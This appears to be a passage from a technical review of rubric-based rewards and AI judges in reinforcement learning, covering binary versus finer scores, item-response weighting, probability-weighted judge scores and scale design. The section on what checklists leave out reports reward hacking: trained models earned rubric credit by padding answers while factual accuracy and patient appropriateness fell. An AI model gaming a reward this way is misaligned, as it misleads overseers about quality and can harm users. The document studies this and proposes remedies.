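For the first answer, the right-hand side is 1 + 1 = 2, which gives an estimated quality of 0.27. At that quality, the chances of passing the three criteria are 0.78, 0.57 and 0.19, so the left-hand side is 0.78 + 0.57 + 2 × 0.19 + 0.27 = 2. For the second answer, the right-hand side is 1 + 2 = 3, which gives an estimated quality of 0.73. The second answer ranks higher because it passed the criterion that best separates good answers from bad ones.

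Difficulty doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so with this logistic curve it never affects which answer ranks higher. If all three criteria had a discrimination of 1, any answer that passed exactly two would get an estimate of 0.30. A curve based on the normal distribution has almost the same shape but breaks these ties:

| Criterion failed | Logistic curve | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0.30 | 0.34 |
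| Middle | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Easiest | 0.30 | 0.25 |

With the normal curve, passing a hard criterion earns more credit and failing an easy one costs more.

### Inferred quality as a reward

Yazdani and colleagues used this idea in a training method called Rubric Response Theory. A small neural network takes the prompt and each criterion as input and predicts the criterion's difficulty and discrimination. An AI judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on each answer, and the method uses the answer's most probable quality, based on the normal curve, as the reward for GRPO. The network is continually trained on new verdicts as the language model improves.

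They also prove that when a formula turns the verdicts into a single score, the score's signal-to-noise ratio can't exceed the criteria's total Fisher information. They define this ratio as the squared rate at which the average score rises with quality, divided by the score's variance. To reach the limit, a weighted total needs weights that depend on the answer's quality. If two criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of weights reaches it at every level of quality.

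The loss from fixed weights can be small. If two criteria each have a discrimination of 1 and their difficulties are 0 and 2, equal weights keep 98% of the available information about an answer with a quality of 0. Differences in discrimination matter more. If both criteria have a difficulty of 0 but one has three times the discrimination of the other, equal weights keep 80% for the same answer.

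Compared with ordinary weighted totals, the new method reduced the share of tied answer pairs from 5.8% to 3.6% on medical prompts, but only from 20.6% to 19.1% on science prompts. Many of the remaining tied pairs probably had identical verdicts on every checklist item, so no way of combining the verdicts could separate them.

Yazdani and colleagues then trained a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on four datasets. Before training, its answers satisfied 71.0% of the criteria on average. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 73.4% and the new method to 75.1%. With two other models, the new method was 0.2 points worse than ordinary GRPO on one and 0.1 points better on the other. They trained each version only once, so the 1.7-point lead on the first model may partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

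Another of their tests suggests why the gains are uneven. They hid one verdict at a time, predicted it from the others, and measured how often each method gave a pass a higher predicted chance of passing than a failure. When the pass and the failure could come from different criteria, the new method was right 79.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for averaging an answer's other verdicts. When they came from the same criterion, both methods scored 65.8%. The new method is therefore better at predicting which criteria are hard, but no better at predicting which answers will pass a given criterion. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so predicting which answers will pass matters more.

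The curve that breaks the ties is also hard to verify. When all criteria had the same discrimination, the normal curve separated 83% of pairs of medical answers that passed the same number of criteria, and the logistic curve separated none. Yet the two curves fitted the verdicts almost equally well, scoring 87.1% and 86.3% on a similar measure. The data therefore provide little evidence that the normal curve orders the tied answers correctly.

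The method may be more useful for reducing the amount of judging. It can select the criteria that provide the most information about the current answers, so that only those are judged. With half the criteria, it came within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with all of them, and training steps were 24–29% faster. However, it scored more than a point lower than the new method with every criterion. Choosing half the criteria at random and using the new reward scored only about 0.4 points lower than choosing them by information.

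Rubric Response Theory also assumes that all criteria reflect one shared quality, so a better answer is more likely to pass each one. This assumption fails when criteria conflict. For example, a longer answer is more likely to list every side effect but less likely to stay under 200 words.

The assumption also makes a criterion's influence depend on its discrimination, meaning how closely it tracks that shared quality, rather than on its importance. If dangerous dosing errors are unrelated to an answer's other strengths, the criterion that checks for them will have low discrimination and little effect on the reward, however many points the rubric's designers gave it.

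### Yes or no against finer scores

Developers could also keep more detail by scoring each criterion more finely. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with scores that compare the probabilities an AI judge assigns to "yes" and "no". A positive score means yes, and a larger one means the judge is more confident. They ranked answers by their average score, then replaced each score with a plain yes or no and ranked the answers again.

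Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used two datasets in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They built PointRubric with six criteria and four answers for each question. RubricHub-6 has 16 criteria and six answers for each prompt. The table gives the share of groups in which the whole ranking was correct and the share in which the top-ranked answer was one of the best.

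| Judge and dataset | Whole order, finer scores | Whole order, yes or no | Top answer, finer scores | Top answer, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.3% | 31.4% | 87.1% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.9% | 62.8% | 96.2% | 95.0% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.9% | 2.3% | 72.2% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 37.0% | 17.2% | 91.0% | 87.5% |

Ties explain most of the largest drop, because Fan and colleagues counted a tie between answers of different quality as an error. They also ranked answers by the judge's probability of "yes". With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, 94% of these probabilities were above 0.98 or below 0.02, so their totals were almost the same as those from yes-or-no verdicts. Using probabilities never corrected a pair that the verdicts had put in the wrong order, but the tiny differences broke ties, and this alone raised the share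 of fully correct rankings from 31.4% to 74.6%.

Finer scores matter less when the judge is good and the goal is to find the best answer. With Qwen3.6-27B on PointRubric, yes-or-no verdicts reduced accuracy by only about 1 point. The correct order in these tests comes from counting the criteria that AI models labeled as satisfied, so yes-or-no verdicts that matched those labels would rank every group perfectly. The finer scores help because the judge makes mistakes and is usually less confident when it does. The tests don't show whether it helps to record how well an answer satisfies a criterion.

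### Why equalizing the criteria did not help

Finer scores create a new problem, because the judge's scores differ more between passes and failures on some criteria than on others. If satisfying criterion A raises the score by 20 on average and satisfying criterion B raises it by 2, A counts ten times as much as B even when their weights are equal.

As a remedy, Fan and colleagues rescaled every criterion so that satisfying it raised the score by 1. The rankings got worse, even though the rescaling used the correct labels, which developers would rarely have. The share of fully correct rankings fell from 75.3% to 70.3% with Mistral-7B on PointRubric, and from 37.0% to 22.0% with Qwen3.6-27B on RubricHub-6.

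Rescaling failed because it also changes the noise. If the scores for A and B both have noise with a standard deviation of 3, dividing by 20 reduces A's noise to 0.15, but dividing by 2 reduces B's only to 1.5, which is larger than the rescaled effect of satisfying a criterion. The original imbalance was partly useful because it gave little influence to criteria that the judge could barely assess, much as low discrimination does in item response theory.

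The imbalance still lowers accuracy when the worse answer satisfies the criteria with the biggest effects. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the original scores ranked 99% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favored the better answer and 86% when it favored the worse one. Fan and colleagues therefore limited how much any one criterion could contribute. They found a typical low score and a typical high score for each group of answers, and moved any score outside that range to the nearer of the two. This gave fully correct rankings in 77.2% of groups.

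The limit helped more in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B three times with each type of reward and tested it on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks scored out of 100. The average score was 43.3 before training, 45.8 with the original scores, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with the limited scores. The original scores kept the most detail but produced the smallest gain. Fan and colleagues did not train a model on yes-or-no verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show whether those would have done worse.

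*RubricRL* (2025) trained an image generator separately on yes-or-no rewards and continuous ones, then tested whether its pictures matched their descriptions. The generator scored 84.7% with yes-or-no rewards and 81.7% with continuous ones. The test checks requirements such as the number of objects, which a picture either meets or doesn't. The study suggests that continuous rewards can help with subtler features such as color, because they reward improvements too small to change a yes-or-no verdict.

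A third option, such as "partly", is a compromise. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) points out that an answer can improve from a fail to a half mark without changing any yes-or-no verdict. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, similarly call yes-or-no checklists easy to add up but coarse, and present criteria with several described levels as a middle ground.

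### Agreement between judges

A common argument for yes-or-no criteria is that judges agree more about them. Chen and colleagues note that these criteria suit requirements a judge can check objectively, such as whether an answer follows an instruction. Xie and colleagues checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts for PointRubric and agreed with 90.9% of them, weighted by importance. Most disagreements were about softer criteria such as completeness and clarity. Yazdani and colleagues asked an AI judge for each verdict three times and found that only 1.3% of verdicts differed from the majority.

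Neither study compared yes-or-no verdicts with ratings on a scale, so this is only weak evidence that yes-or-no criteria improve agreement. Coarse labels also make agreement look better. Two raters who would give a 4 and a 5 disagree on a scale, but both would probably say yes. Two judges who guess at random, each saying yes 80% of the time, will agree 68% of the time.

### What the checklist leaves out

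Graders can apply a rubric consistently and still reward the wrong thing, because a rubric measures only what it lists. Suppose five criteria each require an answer to mention a particular fact. Two answers mention all five facts, but one also makes a dangerous false claim. Both get full marks, and they still would if each criterion were scored out of 100.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that rubrics tend to be unbalanced in this way. It used an AI model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, had 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require a judge to check that claims are true, or that something is absent, had 8.6%. During training, answers went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, but from 51.6% of the second kind to 49.6%.

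The researchers then had AI judges compare the model's answers to medical questions before and after training. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same three AI systems preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not see the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less factually correct and 2.91 points less concise.

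This pattern fits the idea that training exploited the imbalance, but the study didn't test that by changing the weights, and it trained each version only once. In medical training with a weak AI model as the judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%, while with a stronger judge it stayed between 15% and 21%.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides evidence that adding up the criteria is part of the problem. In its experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters was trained on medical rubrics. The model's score on similar detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which physicians had written to check whether an answer was appropriate for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Cutting the length of its answers by 42% made almost no difference.

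The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see which changes raised or lowered the reward. Naming an extra item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. When the reward is a simple total, a model can therefore make up for a missing emergency referral by adding easy details.

To prevent this, they divided each rubric into groups of criteria and gave credit for a group only if every criterion in it held. With the criteria's original wording, this recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. In the full version of their method, an AI model rewrote each group as one requirement and added a condition that cancelled its credit, such as delaying urgent care. The full version raised the appropriateness score from 26.0 to 36.8 and the detailed rubric score from 32.1 to 35.0. Appropriateness was still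 far below the untrained model's 54.1.

The harm also depended on the subject. For writing tasks, AI judges that saw no rubric almost always preferred the model trained on simple totals to the untrained model.

Grouping makes the signal coarser, since a group of six criteria gets one verdict instead of six. In medicine, the coarser reward was more faithful because the finer one gave credit for fragments of a good answer. But merging all the criteria into one group would bring back the ties that left about two-thirds of the sets of answers with no training signal, so the researchers used two to five groups for each rubric.

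## Do AI judges lose distinctions by giving whole-number scores?

AI judges often lose distinctions by giving whole-number scores. A judge computes a probability for every score on the scale but normally reports only one number, so two answers can tie even when the judge's probabilities for them differ. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, breaks most of these ties and usually puts the better answer ahead. But the decimals in these averages reflect the judge's uncertainty about which score to give, which may not match how much better one answer is or how much people disagree.

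### One number from many probabilities

A language model writes text in small units called tokens. Before writing each one, it computes a probability for every possible token. If developers ask an AI judge for a score from 1 to 5, the next token should be one of five digits. The judge usually reports the most likely digit or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

Suppose a judge computes these probabilities for two answers, E and F:

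| Score | Answer E | Answer F |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% |
| 4 | 55% | 50% |
| 5 | 15% | 40% |
| Most likely score | 4 | 4 |
| Mean score | 3.8 | 4.3 |

Both answers get a 4. The mean is the sum of each score times its probability, which for E is 0.05 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.55 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.8. Developers who run the judge themselves can read its probabilities and keep the distinctions that whole-number scores lose, but nobody can read the impression behind a human rater's 4.

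### Breaking ties

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether the mean is more accurate than the most likely score. They used GPT-4o and three smaller judges on RewardBench and on MT-Bench, a set of human choices between chatbot answers. A tie counted as half right. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. These are the results for two judges that scored each answer separately from 1 to 9:

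| Judge and test | Accuracy, most likely score | Accuracy, mean | Pairs tied on most likely score | Mean's accuracy on those ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 80.5% | 83.2% | 21% | 62% |
| Llama 8B, RewardBench | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |
| Llama 8B, MT-Bench | 71.9% | 81.5% | 45% | 71% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from ties, where both responses have the same most likely score. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, ties made up 17% of pairs, and accuracy on them rose from 50% to 72%. That accounts for 3.7 points of the total 4-point gain. When the most likely scores differed, the two methods were about equally accurate.

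Ties can be even more common on a five-point scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 judges' scores for pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts with GPT-4's preferences. A Llama judge with 70 billion parameters scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs, tied the two answers in 42.5%, and scored the preferred answer lower in 7.4%. On a ten-point scale, ties fell to 27.1% but wrong orders rose to 11.7%. The longer scale broke ties correctly more often than not, though agreement with GPT-4 doesn't prove agreement with people.

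Girrbach and colleagues then tried probability-weighted means on ten sets of paired answers. Compared with ordinary ten-point scores, average accuracy rose from 76% to 80% for the Llama judge but fell from 74% to 64% for Qwen3 14B. They attribute Qwen3's drop to poorly calibrated probabilities. They also trained a simple classifier on Qwen3's internal activations, which reached 78%, so the model contained useful information that its score probabilities didn't reflect.

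Decimal scores helped more when the judge ranked many answers to the same prompt. The Llama judge ranked 22 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and its correlation with GPT-5-Mini's ranking was 0.30 with whole-number scores and 0.45 with mean scores. But mean scores did not improve its average correlation with reference ratings of single answers, which was 0.61 with whole-number scores and 0.60 with mean scores. Whole-number scores on a ten-point scale can track quality well across many answers and still fail to separate the best few.

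### Scores that contradict comparisons

A judge may give one answer a higher score but choose the other in a direct comparison. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce such conflicts by asking for scores out of 100 and taking a weighted mean. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, conflicts fell from 23.3% of pairs to 14.9%. The weighted mean alone, on the five-point scale, reduced conflicts to 17.1%, and the 100-point scale alone reduced them to 17.9%, so each change seems to have contributed.

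However, this measure favors any method that produces fewer ties, because it counts a conflict whenever two scores are equal but the comparison has a winner. Breaking those ties at random would remove half of these conflicts without adding any information. A better test is how close the scores come to human-verified reference scores. The new method had a small advantage on this test, with its score closer than the ordinary one in 51.8% of cases on a five-point scale and 54.5% on a 100-point scale.

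Training experiments also provide some evidence. Wang, Song and colleagues used each scoring method to choose preference pairs for DPO, then tested the trained models on 805 questions. The new method raised the length-adjusted win rate from 19.1% to 20.5% for one model and from 16.8% to 18.5% for another. Differences this small could be due to chance with so few questions.

Comparisons can lose information in the same way when developers show a judge each pair of answers in both orders to cancel position bias. Suppose the judge favors answer E with 90% probability in one order and answer F with 60% in the other. The two verdicts cancel, but the average probability for E is 65%. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that combining the probabilities before picking a winner raised the Llama 8B judge's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. The gain for GPT-4o was at most 1 point, since its verdicts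 depended much less on the order.

### Written reasoning

Many judges write an explanation before giving a score, which usually narrows the distribution of their scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench was 0.039 with written reasoning and 0.103 without it. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that writing the explanation commits the judge to one line of reasoning, and the score follows from it. If the explanation ends "this is a good answer with one small flaw", a 4 may be almost certain, even if another explanation would have led to a 2.

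Using the mean score therefore helps less when the judge reasons first. Leaving out the reasoning made the mean more accurate in 30 of 40 cases where judges gave scores. For the Llama 8B judge on RewardBench, the mean's accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.3% without reasoning, while that of the most likely score rose only from 69.6% to 72.2%. The accuracy of GPT-4o's mean rose by 0.6 points. The smaller judges usually did better with reasoning when they chose between two answers instead of scoring them.

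These results come from brief explanations and a single prompt style, so they may not apply to newer models that reason at length. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models and found that switching from medium to low reasoning effort changed accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points on average. But those models were judging whether answers were correct, and they could see the right answer.

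### When asking again adds nothing

Another way to recover a judge's mean is to ask for a score many times and average the results. One random score is unreliable. When Girrbach and colleagues asked for each score ten times, even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time. In the example, a single random score for each answer would put F ahead 49.5% of the time, tie them 36% and put E ahead 14.5%.

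With enough repetitions, the averages approach 3.8 and 4.3. The variance of a single score is 0.56 for E and 0.41 for F, so with n scores for each answer, the standard error of the difference is √(0.97 / n). Reducing it to 0.05, a tenth of the true gap, takes 388 scores per answer. Reading the probabilities gives the exact gap from one run per answer.

Repeated sampling therefore gives no extra information if the judge writes the score first and developers can read the probability of every score. Lowering the temperature, which controls randomness, can also slightly shift the average that the samples approach. At a temperature of 0.7, likely scores become more likely, and the averages for E and F approach 3.85 and 4.34.

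Sampling several explanations helps when the judge reasons before scoring. Suppose the judge catches a wrong drug dose in half of its explanations, after which its score probabilities have a mean of 2, and misses it in the other half, after which the mean is 4.4. The overall mean is 3.2, but a single explanation would give 2 or 4.4. Developers therefore need several explanations to estimate the overall mean. Averaging the mean from each explanation, instead of the reported scores, removes the randomness of the final scoring step.

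Sampling is also useful when developers can't see all the probabilities. OpenAI's interface showed only the 20 most likely tokens, and when GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 99 without reasoning, the visible scores accounted for about 90% of the total probability.

### Scale length and wording for judges

A longer scale doesn't always produce finer scores. Wang, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o score pairs without reasoning and took its most likely score for each item. When they extended the scale from 9 points to 99, ties rose from 17% to 20% of pairs. One cause is GPT-4o's bias toward round numbers. In a related test, it gave an average probability of 3.6% to each multiple of five but only 0.2% to each number next to a multiple of five. Rounding the mean of the score distribution to the nearest whole number produced ties in only 3% of pairs on the 99-point scale. With the longer scale, the accuracy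 of the unrounded mean fell from 88.0% to 86.7%.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that AI judges were modestly more accurate with finer scales. The judges rated the sentiment or toxicity of about 1,000 sentences, which people had rated from 1 to 7. After the judges' scores were converted to the 1-to-7 scale, their average error was 0.44 points with scales of 0 to 1 (in decimals) and 0 to 100, and 0.55 with scales of 1 to 7 and −3 to 3. Rounding to whole numbers probably explains only part of this difference. If the judges' other errors were roughly normally distributed, it would raise an average error of 0.44 to about 0.50.

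Judges using the −3 to 3 scale also rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because zero looks like "neutral" instead of the middle of the scale. Longer prompts that explained each point on the scale reduced the error. Changing only the scale could shift a judge's average toxicity rating by as much as 0.93 points, but the typical shift was just 0.07 when the −3 to 3 scale was excluded. The apparent meaning of the numbers can therefore matter more than how many there are, as with verbal anchors for people.

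No scale length was best for every judge. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, tested scales from 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 1 to 7, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100 on 30 combinations of judge and dataset, and each scale performed best at least once. Choosing a scale for each combination with separate validation data gave an average correlation with human ratings of 0.187. Always using 1 to 10 gave 0.181, and always using 1 to 5 gave 0.149. Choosing the best scale every time would have given 0.257, so choosing with validation data achieved little of the possible gain.

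Changing the prompt's wording had equally unpredictable effects. Liu and colleagues tried two alternatives to their usual prompt, one with a rubric and one that asked for a critical assessment. The usual prompt was best in eight of 12 settings, but the critical wording raised one judge's correlation on translations by 0.30.

These choices can also change which judge looks best. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three of ten judges when rating sentiment on seven-point scales, but ranked eighth to tenth on the 0 to 100 scale. Averaging three different models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35–37%. The benefit can be smaller when judges make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.78 between the errors of six judges. Six such judges are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones under the earlier formula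 for pooled raters.

### What the decimals mean

A mean score of 4.3 can result from the judge's doubt about whether the answer contains an error, from an answer on the border between two labels, or from the judge's habit of choosing certain numbers. None of these measures strength of preference, so mean scores, like choice frequencies, can give too much weight to an obvious typo. If correcting the typo moves all of a judge's probability from 4 to 5, the mean rises by 1 point. If the judge puts all its probability on 4 for a safe answer and splits it evenly between 2 and 5 for a possibly dangerous one, the means differ by only 0.5.

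Like an average of human ratings, the mean treats the steps between scores as equal. F would stay ahead of E with any spacing, but if the top label counted as 8 instead of 5, the gap between their means would grow from 0.5 to 1.25.

Liu and colleagues show that if a judge's probabilities match the distribution of human scores, predicting the mean gives the smallest expected squared error. Under the same condition, predicting the most likely score gives the best chance of matching a human score exactly. For answer E, predicting the mean of 3.8 would give an expected squared error of 0.56, compared with 0.60 for predicting 4, but a prediction of 4 would be exactly right 55% of the time. Liu and colleagues do not establish that judges' probabilities match the distribution of human scores.

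Even the mean discards some information. On a scale from 1 to 3, a judge split evenly between 1 and 3 has the same mean as one that is certain of a 2. Liu and colleagues trained a model to combine the scores of six judges and measured its correlation with human ratings. The correlation was 0.263 using only the most likely scores, 0.310 using only the means and 0.367 using both. Replacing these with a fuller summary of the score probabilities raised it only to 0.378, an increase that could be due to chance.

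A judge's uncertainty is also different from disagreement among people. A judge might be certain of a 3 when half of raters would give a 1 and half a 5. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested how closely the two match, using 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2 that several people had rated from 0 to 4. They measured how far probability would have to move along the scale to turn the judge's distribution of scores into the human one. For helpfulness, the average distance was 0.75 points for GPT-4o's full distribution, compared with 0.87 for its most likely score alone. Part of the remaining distance comes from having only a few human ratings per answer.

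GPT-4o's distribution was also somewhat wider when people disagreed about an answer's helpfulness (correlation 0.24) or correctness (0.36), but the correlation was about zero for complexity and verbosity. On MT-Bench, where people chose between two answers, using the full distribution barely improved the match with human choices. On the comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the judges' uncertainty was not correlated with human disagreement, and a single fixed prediction matched people's choices better than the full distribution did.
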